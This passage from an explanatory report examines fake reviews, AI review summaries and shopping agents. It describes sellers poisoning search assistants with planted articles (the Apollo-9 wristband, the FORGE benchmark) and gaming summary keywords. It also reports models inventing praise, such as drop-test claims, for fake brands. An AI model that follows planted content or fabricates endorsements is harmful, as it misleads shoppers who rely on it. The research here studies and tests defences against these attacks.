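The smaller the starting weight, the longer an honest newcomer takes to reach full weight. If every purchase goes like the kettle Ana liked, he needs 22 purchases starting from 1%, and 54 starting from 0.001%. Resnick and Sami later proved that any system with a limit of this kind has to discard some useful information from honest raters. That loss is tolerable when a critic reviews hundreds of films, but most customers review a kettle once and would never get beyond the starting weight.

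### Deposits that cheats forfeit

The other way to make a name expensive is to require a deposit, or stake, that its owner loses if he cheats. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a seller whose reputation brings in business. He can earn a fee on that business, or steal some of the money customers have entrusted to him and start again under a new name. A better reputation increases the future fees he would lose by stealing, but also the amount he could steal.

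In one of their settings, the seller earns a fee of 6% and could steal 70%, and he values each period's income at 90% of the previous one's. Suppose customers entrust him with $1,000 a period. Honest trade brings in $60 a period, worth $600 in total at that discount rate. Stealing gets him $700 at once, so he steals, and the more business his reputation attracts, the more he gains by it. (This leaves out what he could earn under the new name.)

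Now suppose he must deposit 20% of the money he handles, or $200. Stealing then nets him only $500. Tying up the deposit costs him 3% of it each period, or $6, so honest trade earns him $54 a period and is worth $540. He stays honest because that is more than he would get by stealing.

The honest seller has given up a tenth of his income. Gatta and colleagues also find that larger deposits lead honest sellers to put less effort into their service, because extra business is worth less to them. The researchers suggest paying interest on deposits to reduce the burden.

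The deposit grows with the amount of business, so a newcomer doesn't need much money at first, but he has trouble finding customers. In the numerical examples, a seller with a new name gets about 1% of the business of one with a perfect record. That gap also helps to keep established sellers honest, and cheating is generally less attractive in the model when a cheat has to start again than when he can keep part of his old reputation. Having few customers at first therefore works like dues, and it affects honest newcomers as well as cheats.

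Xiong and colleagues recommend something similar for people who post ratings, such as a deposit they forfeit if someone successfully disputes the rating. Few ordinary customers would accept this. A customer who gets $2 worth of satisfaction from helping strangers won't tie up $20 to do it, especially if an angry seller can dispute her complaint. Deposits suit sellers better, because they have an income to protect.

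The model isn't based on data, and it assumes that a seller who cheats always loses the deposit. Real platforms catch only some cheating sellers. If they caught half, the deposit would have to be twice as large to have the same effect, and maintaining it would cost honest sellers twice as much.

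## Whether AI summaries discount fake reviews or amplify them

A site could also apply these weights in the software that reads reviews for people. Amazon, Best Buy, Google's app store and others now show an AI summary above the reviews, so many shoppers see it before any single review. Optimists expect AI to discount fake reviews, because it can read every review and compare the accounts and the wording, which no shopper has time to do. Sceptics expect AI to amplify them, because software that looks for common themes gives the most influence to whoever repeats a theme.

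### What an AI reader could do in principle

Amazon presents its AI summaries as resistant to fake reviews. When it launched them in August 2023, it said that its models check thousands of data points for signs of fraud, including links between accounts, sign-in activity and review history, and that the summaries "use only our trusted review corpus from verified purchases". Amazon also says that AI checks each review for signs of fakery before the site publishes it.

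Software has advantages over shoppers in detecting fake reviews. Suppose a kettle has 800 reviews. A shopper who reads ten of them won't notice that thirty others praised the spout in the same week. Software can compare every review with every other, about 320,000 pairs, and look up what else each reviewer has reviewed. He and colleagues used shared reviewers to identify most of the sellers who bought fakes, while shoppers do little better than guess.

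The account checks Amazon describes determine whether a review goes up, and the summary then draws on whatever is posted. Amazon doesn't mention giving less weight in the summary to reviewers with doubtful histories. Using only verified purchases excludes few fakes, since people recruited to write fake reviews usually buy the products. Fortune (2023), reporting on the launch of the summaries, cited reports that fakery affects 15% to 40% of Amazon's reviews.

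Meng and colleagues tested chat models and found that an AI given only the text of a review is no better than a shopper at spotting fakes.

A summary may also be easier to manipulate than shoppers are. Each shopper reads different reviews and discounts them in her own way, so a fake that fools one may not fool the next. But everyone who opens the product page sees much the same summary, and the seller can read it to check whether his fakes have worked.

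Zhai and Ching (2026) argue in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* that Amazon's summary method unintentionally gives fake reviews extra influence.

### How Amazon's summaries work

Amazon has described its method only in outline, in statements such as AWS's *Going beyond AI assistants* (2025), a post from its cloud business. From these, Zhai and Ching piece together three steps:

1. Software goes through a product's reviews and extracts the keywords that customers mention most, such as "ease of use". Zhai and Ching saw at most eight on a page.
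2. For each keyword, the software takes the reviews that mention it and classifies each mention as positive or negative. The combined result appears as a check mark, a minus sign or a neutral label.
3. A small language model turns the keywords and labels into a paragraph that begins "Customers say".

A review that mentions none of the keywords has no effect on the labels, and one that mentions three of them counts three times. A simple average of star ratings counts every review once. (The rating that Amazon displays is more complicated, because Amazon gives more weight to recent reviews and verified purchases.)

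This matters because customers and recruits tend to write about different things. A recruit who has barely opened the box will probably call the kettle good quality, easy to use and worth the money, which could match three keywords. A customer who has used it for a month might write that the lid jams when she fills it past the line. If nobody else mentions the lid, her complaint matches no keywords. Zhai and Ching warn that software better at finding common themes would make the problem worse.

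### How ten fakes can flip a label

Suppose a kettle has 200 honest reviews that average 4 stars. Twenty of them mention build quality, 8 with praise and 12 with complaints. Suppose also that a keyword gets a check mark if at least 60% of its mentions are positive and a minus sign if at most 40% are. These thresholds are invented. The seller then recruits ten people to post five-star reviews that praise the build quality.

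| | Honest reviews only | After ten fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reviews | 200 | 210 |
| Average rating | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Reviews that mention build quality | 20 | 30 |
| Share of those mentions that are positive | 40% | 60% |
| Label for build quality | Minus sign | Check mark |

The ten fakes barely move the average, but they change the summary from a complaint about build quality to praise for it. At about $20 each, they cost the seller about $200. Raising the average by half a star would take 200 fakes, or about $4,000. On Amazon, the ten fakes would raise the displayed rating a little more than in the table, because they are recent and come from verified purchases.

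Flipping a label takes more fake reviews as honest mentions accumulate. If 200 customers had mentioned build quality in the same proportions, the seller would need 100 fakes. Products with few reviews are therefore the most exposed, and their sellers are also the most likely to buy fakes. Some of these products have no summary, because Amazon shows one only when reviews have enough in common. About 14,500 of the 16,851 products sampled in an April 2026 draft by Zhai and Ching had a summary. Recruited reviewers who repeat each other might help a new product qualify for one.

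### Whether fake reviews repeat themselves

Nobody outside Amazon can say for certain which of its reviews are fake, so Zhai and Ching used three proxies: an archive of reviews that earlier research had linked to recruited reviewers, products with low grades from the review-checking site RateBud, and products that Amazon sells itself. Amazon almost never buys fake reviews, so its own products should have fewer of them.

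In the archive, they counted a five-star review as fake if He and colleagues had classified the product's seller as a buyer of fake reviews and another team had classified the review's author as a fake reviewer. These reviews averaged 61 words, compared with 45 for the others. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also rated their text slightly more positive than that of honest five-star reviews, at 4.66 out of five against 4.57.

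Zhai and Ching converted each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, to measure how similar the reviews were. Fake reviews of the same product had more similar embeddings than honest ones. The researchers then ran a program that groups similar reviews and leaves out those that resemble no others, which is the first step in common keyword tools. About 50% of the fake reviews fell into a group and so counted as mentioning a common keyword, compared with 42% of the other reviews and 44% of honest five-star reviews.

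The gap is modest and depends on the method. With a different embedding model, the shares were 67% for fakes, 63% for the other reviews and 65% for honest five-star reviews. With that model, the difference between the fakes and the honest five-star reviews could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29).

The April draft has a more direct test, based on the keywords on Amazon's own pages. On average, a fake review mentioned 0.40 of a product's keywords, an honest review 0.21, and an honest five-star review 0.26. By this measure, a fake review had nearly twice as much influence on the summary as an honest one.

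Length explains part of the difference. The fakes in this sample were about 25% longer than the honest reviews and a third longer than the honest five-star ones. Measured per word, which roughly corrects for length, fakes mentioned keywords about 50% more often than honest reviews but only about 17% more often than honest five-star reviews. Much of the fakes' advantage over genuine praise therefore comes from sellers asking for long reviews, which language models can write at no extra cost.

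### Suspect products on Amazon

To see what Amazon's own software does, Zhai and Ching downloaded the summaries and keyword counts for 16,921 products on September 29, 2025. They took products from up to seven pages of results for each of 163 popular searches. Amazon sold about 30% of the products itself. RateBud, which grades the credibility of a product's reviews from A to F, gave about 11% of the products a C or worse.

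For each product, they added up the mentions of all its keywords and divided by the number of reviews. The result was 0.74 for products with low grades and 0.40 for the rest. These figures are mentions per review, as the April draft labels them, because a review that mentions three keywords counts three times. The January draft presents them as the shares of reviews that feed the summary, 74% and 40%. The true shares are probably lower for both groups.

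The limit of eight keywords could have created some of this gap, because a popular product may have more common themes than the page can show. When Zhai and Ching left out products at the limit, the figures were 0.55 and 0.31, so most of the gap remained. Products that Amazon sold itself had 0.33 mentions per review, compared with 0.45 for those of other sellers.

The summaries of low-graded products were also more favourable than their ratings justified. Zhai and Ching compared these products with other outside sellers' products that had similar ratings and appeared on the same page of search results. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries of the low-graded products as about 0.1 stars more positive on average. The difference is small, but it is a third of the range between 4.3 and 4.6 stars, which contained half of the products in the data.

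RateBud's grades are the weakest part of this evidence because they partly reflect the quality of a product's review text and the timing of its reviews. If RateBud marks products down for generic reviews, low-graded products will tend to have reviews with common themes whether or not anyone paid for them. The comparison with Amazon's own products avoids this problem, but Amazon chooses what to stock, and its products may differ from other sellers' in many ways besides their reviews.

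### Expensive products and sales ranks

Zhai and Ching checked this by repeating the comparison between Amazon's own products and other sellers' products at higher and higher prices. Sellers usually refund the purchase price to the people they recruit to write fake reviews, so they should buy fewer fakes for expensive products. At high enough prices, the two groups had similar numbers of mentions per review. Above $100, their summaries were also about equally positive. If the earlier gaps came only from the way Amazon chooses its stock, they should probably have appeared among expensive products too.

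This is the best evidence that fake reviews are responsible, but it assumes that expensive products have few of them. The cost of a fake review does not guarantee that, because by He and colleagues' formula, a $250 product that costs $150 to make needs the same 2.4 extra sales to pay for one as a $25 product that costs $15. Reviewers may be harder to recruit for the $250 product, though, because each has to spend the $250 and trust a stranger to refund it. Zhai and Ching also cite the founder of Fakespot, a review-checking service, who said that most buyers of fake reviews sell products for about $15 to $40.

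They then compared the sales ranks, from 2022 to 2024, of products in the same category and on the same page of search results. After Amazon introduced summaries, the rank number of low-graded products fell by about 20% relative to the others (95% interval roughly 6% to 33%), which means they sold more. The rank number of Amazon's own products rose by about 10%. Neither group's ranks had followed a significantly different trend before the summaries.

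The timing fits the theory, but summaries may not have caused the change. Zhai and Ching had no comparison group of similar products without summaries. ChatGPT had come out nine months earlier, so sellers may have been posting more fake reviews anyway.

The choice of products could also produce this result. The grades date from 2025, and the products ranked high in search results that year. A product whose seller paid to raise its ranking in 2024 would be in the sample with a low grade and an improving rank, even if summaries had no effect on shoppers.

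### How much a summary sways a shopper

The harm from a skewed summary depends on how much shoppers rely on it. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking 278 people in the United States to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. They reversed the judgments in Amazon's real summaries to create a positive and a negative version of each. Some participants saw the summary before four real reviews, and others saw it afterwards. All of them rated their attitude to each product on a five-point scale at every stage.

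The researchers estimated that a summary moved attitudes in its own direction by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and 0.4 points when it came after them. A negative summary that came first lowered attitudes by about 1.5 points, while a positive one raised them by only 0.3. Positive summaries may have had little room to raise attitudes because participants already liked the products from their descriptions.

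Most of the kettle seller's benefit from flipping a label would therefore come from removing the minus sign. His gain would be much smaller than these figures, because Wang and colleagues reversed every judgment in a summary, while his ten fakes change only one.

When the summary and the reviews disagreed, participants sided more with the reviews. This protects shoppers who read past the summary, but Amazon puts the summary first, and the experiment on Trip.com found that summaries drew users' attention away from detailed reviews. Shoppers may also not notice how much summaries influence them. Participants consistently rated reviews as more helpful, even though summaries sometimes affected their judgments more.

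### Fakes that don't resemble each other

Zhai and Ching's argument depends on fake reviews resembling each other, but Lerman and colleagues point out that AI-written fakes could be more diverse than older ones. Suppose a seller asks a chatbot for fifty reviews that each praise something different, such as the cord, the handle or the colour. Few will match a common keyword, so the summary will give them no more weight than honest reviews.

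But reviews can differ in wording and still share a theme. Software that matches meaning could count "feels solid" and "survived a fall off the counter" as praise for build quality, so a seller can ask for fifty different stories that all praise it. He can find the themes that matter on the product page, which lists them as keywords and lets shoppers see how many positive and negative mentions each one has (Amazon, 2023). These fakes would get past a filter that looks for near-copies and still add fifty positive mentions. Language models could make the bias worse if sellers understand how the summary works.

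Sellers who use chatbots carelessly may also produce repetitive reviews. Lerman and colleagues cite research in which AI-written reviews were less specific and more mechanically structured than human ones, though newer models may write differently.

Honest reviewers could also narrow the gap. A customer who asks a chatbot to expand her notes, or follows prompts like Yelp's, will probably cover more of the standard themes. Her review would then count for more in the summary, but it might lose the detail about the jamming lid.

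The existing data can't show which of these effects is larger. Zhai and Ching identified the fakes in the archive partly through research on sellers who were recruiting reviewers in 2019 and 2020, so people probably wrote most of them. The gap between suspect and other products was still large among the products they collected in 2025, which also have newer reviews, but the keyword counts combine each product's old and new reviews.

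A controlled test could separate the effects. Researchers could build a summariser that follows Amazon's three steps and run it on honest reviews of several hundred products. They would then add the same number of five-star reviews to each product in five different versions:

- genuine reviews from other customers, as a baseline
- fakes by known recruits
- synthetic fakes from a simple prompt
- synthetic fakes with deliberately varied themes
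- synthetic fakes that tell varied stories about the keywords on the page

If the bias comes from fakes sharing themes, fakes with varied themes should flip about as many labels as the genuine reviews do. If sellers can exploit the keywords, fakes written to target those keywords should flip the most labels.

A copy may behave differently from Amazon's own software, so researchers would also need to check real product pages. They could record the summaries of products whose sellers are recruiting reviewers on Facebook, then record them again after Amazon deletes some of the reviews. If fakes have extra influence, the summaries should become less favourable than the change in star ratings would predict. Amazon could get an answer sooner by recalculating its past summaries without the reviews it later deleted as fake and counting how many labels change.

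## How shopping agents and search assistants respond to planted reviews

Amazon can check the accounts behind the reviews it summarises, but a search assistant, which looks up web pages and writes an answer from them, often reads articles and forum posts that anyone could have published. On March 15, 2026, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, showed how sellers exploit this on its annual consumer rights programme. An industry insider working with CCTV's reporters got AI models to recommend a smart wristband that didn't exist.

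### The Apollo-9 wristband

City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026) describes how an insider bought a program called Liqing GEO from an online shop. GEO stands for generative engine optimization, which means publishing or editing web content so that AI assistants recommend a given product. He entered false details about a wristband called the Apollo-9, and the program wrote more than a dozen articles with made-up customer feedback and a rating that put the wristband first in its industry. The program then posted two of the articles from accounts prepared in advance.

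Two hours later, the insider asked an AI model about the Apollo-9 by name, and it repeated claims from the two articles. Over the next three days he posted 11 more, disguised as expert reviews, industry rankings and customer testimonials. He then asked major models to recommend a health bracelet without naming one, and two of them listed the Apollo-9.

A model's recommendation of the Apollo-9 in a general list is more worrying than its answer to a question about the product by name. Nobody else had written about the wristband, so a model asked about it by name could draw only on the planted articles, and few shoppers ask about a product they have never heard of. To get onto a general list, the Apollo-9 had to compete with real wristbands.

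Sellers can buy this as a service. China Media Project's *AI poisoning* (2026) reports that three-month subscriptions on the marketplaces Taobao and JD.com cost 3,600 to 32,800 yuan ($520 to $4,765). The cheapest costs about as much as 26 fake Amazon reviews at $20 each. One provider told CCTV, as a sales pitch, that it had served more than 200 clients and could get them into the top three on any AI platform. The founder of another firm said that every business does this while hoping its rivals won't, much like the rat race Dellarocas described for ratings.

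The Star's *When 'poisoned' AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports that some users were still getting recommendations for the Apollo-9 a day after the broadcast, but most chatbots soon identified it as fake. The blogger aritang attributes the correction to news coverage rather than any new ability to spot planted articles, and writes that a video maker repeated the trick the next day with a different invented product. According to Cheng's *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (2026), ByteDance said its chatbot Doubao was unaffected, while Alibaba said such techniques didn't affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model. Alibaba's answer doesn't address the problem, because a model can reason well from false articles and still recommend a fake product.

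China had no rules specific to GEO at the time. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, argue that existing laws on advertising and unfair competition cover invented rankings, ratings and expert reviews, even if no AI system has repeated them. Publishing true information in the hope that an assistant will use it is lawful. In June, Beijing Youth Daily, in *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), found that the trade had continued under gentler names such as "source management". Pentzek (2026), in *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*, reports that voluntary industry standards on contracts, pricing and manipulation followed.

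### Swapping one brand for another

CCTV tested one product on a few models. Luo and Chen (2026) ran a broader test in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, using a benchmark they built called FORGE. It measures what a model does after reading a doctored page, assuming the page has already reached the search results. For each of 225 products and services, from phones to restaurants in Shenzhen, they ran a web search in Chinese and saved the first ten usable pages. In the top three, they replaced the most prominent real brand with an invented one and changed nothing else. They gave all ten pages to each of 12 models and asked for five recommendations.

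On average, the models included the invented brand in 43% of their answers and put it first in more than half of those. When Luo and Chen gave the models some of the original pages as a check, no model named an invented brand.

A harsher test on 75 of the products replaced the three pages with synthetic articles that reviewed the invented brand. This is closer to what the Apollo-9 software did.

| Model | Recommended the fake after a brand swap in three pages | Recommended the fake after reading three synthetic articles |
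|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 28% | 76% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31% | 73% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 37% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40% | 99% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 46% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 85% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 73% | 100% |
| Ministral 3 (8B, reasoning) | 74% | 99% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better against the synthetic articles, and Luo and Chen suspect that it filters out text written in that style. Adding one promotional paragraph to each page was the weakest attack, averaging 25%, probably because the real brands were still on the page.

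Altering one page instead of three may be enough. Luo and Chen tested this on six models with downloadable weights, but only for phones, computers, appliances and electronic accessories. When the altered page was the top search result, GLM and Ministral recommended the fake 27% of the time, and the other four models did so 2% to 11% of the time. An altered page lower in the results had almost no effect. The models resisted best in these product categories, so a single page might work more often for a restaurant.

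Luo and Chen call their results lower bounds, because a determined seller could write more persuasive pages. But their figures assume that the seller's pages already rank in the top three, so they overstate how often a typical attempt would work. Reaching the top may not be very hard, since for 52% of the searches the top result came from a site where anyone can post, such as a forum or a question-and-answer site.

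### Products the models don't know

The invented brand appeared in 82% of answers about restaurants, 61% of those about personal services and 60% of those about dietary supplements. It appeared in only 23% of answers about phones and computers and 30% of those about home appliances such as kettles.

To find out why, Luo and Chen asked the models for recommendations without giving them any web pages. In categories where the models mostly named the same real brands, they also tended to resist the fake ones (a correlation of −0.65 between agreement and the share of answers with a fake). A model whose training data mentions the same few phone makers thousands of times has some basis for doubting a new one, but much less for doubting a new noodle bar in Shenzhen. Shoppers also most need advice in categories like noodle bars.

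The order was the same in English, where the fake appeared in 43% of answers about smartphones, 58% about skincare and 87% about restaurants in San Francisco. Gemini 3.1 Pro did 40 percentage points worse in English than in Chinese, though the English test used only 30 products.

A genuine new brand would be as unfamiliar to these models as the fake ones were, so rejecting every unfamiliar name would also shut out honest newcomers.

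### Reasoning and invented praise

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Luo and Chen ran two of the smaller models on all 225 products with this feature on and off. With reasoning off, Qwen3.5-9B recommended the fake brand 18 percentage points less often and GLM-4.6V-Flash 9 points less often. They think that reasoning about planted pages tends to lead a model to favor the fake brand.

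When a model noticed that a brand was fake and rejected it, its reasoning was about six times as long as when it recommended the brand. Longer reasoning may therefore help protect shoppers, but a model may also write more because it already has doubts.

Models also made up praise for the fakes. One test used an invented screen protector brand called Langyu. Claude Opus 4.7 said it was often recommended in technical communities and had survived repeated drop tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro called it a favourite of reviewers and user forums. None of these claims appeared in the altered pages. Across the benchmark, answers that recommended a fake used phrases like these 1.5 to 11 times as often as answers that didn't.

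### Four defences

Luo and Chen first tried telling the models to be cautious about unfamiliar brands and to give more weight to claims supported by several sources. On average, this raised the share of answers with a fake by 10.5 percentage points. The share rose by an average of 24 points for the six proprietary models, and by 44 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but fell by about 3 for the other six models. Luo and Chen suggest that the instruction makes a model think about a brand it would otherwise have ignored.

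Researchers also tested two filters that delete recommendations from the finished answer. One keeps a brand only if the same model would name it without reading web pages. It removed 95% of the fakes but also 62% to 79% of the genuine recommendations, depending on the model. It also defeats the purpose of searching the web, since the model can recommend only brands it already knew.

The other filter allows a brand only if it appears in at least four of the ten pages. It caught 90% of the fakes but also deleted 52% to 73% of the genuine recommendations. It caught so many fakes largely because Luo and Chen had planted the brand in only three pages. A seller who got a fourth page into the results could pass the filter.

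The last defence reorders the pages before the model reads them. News outlets and brands' own sites go first, then shops, then sites where anyone can post. This cut the share of answers containing a fake recommendation from 50% to 42% in the six models tested, and it discarded no genuine recommendations. It stopped 219 fake recommendations but caused 106 new ones, because some of the altered pages were on news or shop sites and moved up the list. Real sellers would find it harder to plant pages on those sites, so reordering might work better in practice than in FORGE. It would help less if sellers paid news sites to run their articles.

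AI companies are also trying to filter planted pages out of search results. DeepSeek said in October 2026 that its new search service would screen out GEO manipulation. *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信* (Xunkong, 2026) points out that the filter may not recognise every attempt.

### How agents respond to ratings

A shopping agent on a marketplace has less text to work with than a search assistant and relies heavily on ratings, review counts, prices and badges. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested how 17 models use this information. Their tool, ABxLab, changes a web page before the agent sees it. Each agent had two similar products open in a mock online shop and had to put one in the cart for a user with no stated preferences.

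Having the higher rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by 30 to 80 percentage points in 14 of the 17 models. Thirty people given the same choices favoured the higher-rated product by only 5 points, which could be due to chance. A full extra star rarely had much more effect than a small lead, so a seller may need only enough fake reviews to rate slightly above the next product.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, put a price on that edge. Their simulator, ACES, showed agents a page of eight products based on Amazon listings and randomly varied the positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges. They estimated a score for each product from these features, and the chance that an agent picks product j is

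exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all eight products

For GPT-4.1, each star adds 8.3 to the score, so an extra 0.1 stars multiplies the odds of selection by exp(0.83), or about 2.3. If a product had a 10% chance of being picked, the extra 0.1 stars would raise it to 20% with GPT-4.1, 15% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Suppose a $30 defective kettle has 200 honest reviews averaging 4 stars. Its seller needs 23 five-star fakes to raise the average to 4.1. At about $10 each, they cost him around $230, and he makes more than $22 on each extra sale. If agents like GPT-4.1 had been picking his kettle 10% of the time, he would recover the cost of the fakes once those agents had bought about 100 kettles of any brand. The higher review count would help too, since all three models were also more likely to pick products with more reviews.

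But agents don't respond reliably to small differences. When one listing was rated 0.1 higher than otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 4 chose another listing 29% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 15% of the time.

The models also penalised labelled advertising. A "Sponsored" label cut a 10% chance of selection to between 8% and 9%, while the platform's "Overall Pick" badge raised it to between 20% and 43%. Fake reviews carry no such label, so agents can't penalise them in the same way.

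### The price of a claim

Sellers can also influence agents without faking reviews, by making claims about their customers. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured the effect in money in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They showed a model two matched products, added a sentence to the description of one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The percentage increase in price is what the sentence is worth to the seller.

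The table gives the results for headphones.

| Sentence added | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | 10.4% | 1.8% | 9.8% | 13.4% |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 21.4% | 14.0% | 8.0% | 8.7% | 15.1% |
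| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 8.4% | 1.6% | 4.0% | 14.0% |

For GPT-4o, the claim about 10,000 customers was worth about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones, or 13% of the price. Any seller can make that claim, whatever his sales. In the eBay experiment with postcards, buyers paid about 8% more to a seller with a real record of more than 2,000 positive ratings. The settings are too different for a close comparison, but the unverified claim seems to have influenced the agent at least as much as years of good service influenced those buyers.

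At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with a neutral factual sentence nearly every time, just as it did with the claim about 10,000 customers, but it stopped choosing the neutral one when its price rose by about 2%. A test at equal prices alone would have missed most of the difference between the two sentences' effects.

The percentages are rough because they come from only six pairs of headphones, and the value of the 10,000-customer claim ranged from 10% to more than 26% between pairs. Results for coffee machines were similar. The figures also depend on how sensitive a model is to price. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing some products at more than double the price, but it often chose the more expensive of two identical products anyway.

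### Trusted names and useful instructions

Agents also respond to the name attached to a piece of information. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models near-identical items attributed to different news outlets, research journals and shopping sites. Several models, especially the larger ones, consistently favoured some names over others. Some of this is sensible, as when Best Buy won 97% of comparisons for electronics but only 51% for groceries.

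A site's name is a poor guide to whether an individual review is trustworthy, though, because a planted post on a respected forum benefits from the forum's reputation. Khan and colleagues also warn that attackers could imitate names that models favour. When the researchers swapped the source labels on real news stories, the models' choices shifted with the labels, and telling the models not to favour any source made little difference.

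More specific instructions worked better. Khan and colleagues asked models to choose between Amazon sellers offering the same product. GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest 48% of the time by default and 70% of the time when told to focus on price. In ABxLab, claims of expert approval lost almost all their effect when the agent was told that its user didn't trust experts. Agents seem to follow instructions about what to weigh more readily than instructions to be discerning, such as the sceptical prompt that backfired in FORGE. However, an agent told to ignore ratings will also ignore honest ones.

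### Newer models

Companies have replaced many of the models in these studies. The newest in ABxLab was GPT-5. ACES used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for its main results, and most of the models that Khan and colleagues tested were small or old. Buecheler and colleagues published in October 2026 but ran their full set of tests on GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and Jev. Jev is a newer kind of model that returns a probability for each choice instead of text. It valued the 10,000-customer claim at 2% and the 100,000-customer claim at 15%. FORGE tested the most recent general models, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 too.

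None of these studies tests the successors to the models they tested, and their results are weak evidence of how those successors behave. Newer releases in ACES made fewer basic mistakes, such as missing the cheapest of several identical products. But in ABxLab, GPT-5 responded more strongly to ratings than GPT-4o did. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured products at the bottom of the page, while the final version favoured those at the top.

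The best evidence on current search assistants comes from tests on the live web. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a test in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four English-language tools cited it within a week, but most of the researchers' posts on other topics had no such effect. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* recounts an earlier stunt in which a journalist wrote a web page naming himself the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, and leading chatbots repeated it within a day. An invented subject has no competing pages, while a kettle seller must compete with many genuine pages about kettles, so these tests are better evidence about obscure products than about popular ones.

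### Blocked from the reviews

An assistant could do better by reading reviews on the marketplace itself, where most reviewers at least had to buy the product, but Amazon restricts this. In November 2025 Amazon accused the AI company Perplexity of disguising its Comet browser's automated shopping as human activity. In March 2026 Amazon won a preliminary injunction that blocked Comet's shopping agent from its site.

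Amazon's defences against automated reading have also affected real customers. According to TechSpot's *Amazon blocked some shoppers from seeing reviews* (2026), these shoppers could see only eight reviews per product and couldn't sort or filter them. One of them, Fred Hall, was researching a dehumidifier and usually read low ratings to look for faults. A support agent told him he had broken the rules on gathering customers' content, and he regained access several days later, after appealing. Amazon said such cases were isolated and that it had worked to restore access. It wouldn't say how many people were affected or what triggers a block, and hasn't said whether the blocks are connected to its dispute with Perplexity.

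Eight reviews are too few for an agent to detect a campaign of planted ones. If 30 of a kettle's 800 reviews are fakes praising the spout, a random sample of eight will include two or more of them only about 3% of the time.

Amazon has good reasons to limit automated reading of its reviews, including stopping competitors from copying them and fraudsters from studying them. But an outside agent that can't read them has to rely more on the open web, where a seller can post praise without buying anything. Amazon's own assistant can read the reviews, but Amazon earns a commission on whatever the assistant persuades the shopper to buy.

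## How an AI reader should weigh reviews that may be synthetic

An AI system that reads reviews for a shopper, whether Amazon or an outside company runs it, has to decide how much each review should count. It has to estimate how likely each review is to be fake, and the rules of probability then give the review's weight. Recognising chatbot prose isn't enough, because honest customers use chatbots and people recruited to post fake reviews can write them without one.

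### Twelve reviews of a kettle

Suppose 80% of honest reviews of a good kettle are positive, compared with 40% for a poor one. Before reading any reviews, the system considers the kettle equally likely to be good or poor. It then finds nine positive reviews and three negative ones.

A positive review is twice as likely if the kettle is good (0.8 / 0.4), so each one doubles the odds that it is good. A negative review is a third as likely (0.2 / 0.6), so each one divides the odds by three. Starting from even odds, the twelve reviews give

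odds = 2⁹ / 3³ = 512 / 27 ≈ 19

Odds of 19 to 1 mean a 95% chance that the kettle is good.

Now suppose that half of all reviews are fake and every fake is positive. A good kettle's reviews are then 90% positive (the fake half, plus 80% of the honest half), and a poor kettle's are 70% positive. A positive review multiplies the odds by only 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.29. Negative reviews make up 10% of the total for a good kettle and 30% for a poor one, so each still divides the odds by three:

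odds = 1.29⁹ / 3³ ≈ 9.6 / 27 ≈ 0.36

The chance that the kettle is good falls to 26%. The same steps work for any share of fakes, and Knapp's formula applies similar reasoning to a single numerical score.

| Share of reviews that are fake | Each positive review multiplies the odds by | Its weight compared with an honest review | Chance that the kettle is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 95% |
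| 10% | 1.78 | 0.83 | 87% |
| 25% | 1.55 | 0.63 | 65% |
| 50% | 1.29 | 0.36 | 26% |
| 75% | 1.12 | 0.16 | 9% |

The buyer of the $30 kettle in the opening example needed a 75% chance that it was sound. Given these reviews, she should not buy it if about 19% or more of them are fake.

Negative reviews keep their full weight in this example because nobody fakes a complaint. Fake positive reviews lower both kettles' complaint rates in the same proportion, so the ratio between the rates stays the same. That ratio changes if rivals plant complaints. Suppose half of all reviews are still fake, but a fifth of the fakes are now negative. A complaint then only halves the odds that the kettle is good, a positive review multiplies them by 1.33, and the chance that it is good is 62%. An AI reader can give complaints nearly full weight on Amazon, where planting them is expensive, but should discount them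 on sites where anyone can post.

### When nobody knows the share of fakes

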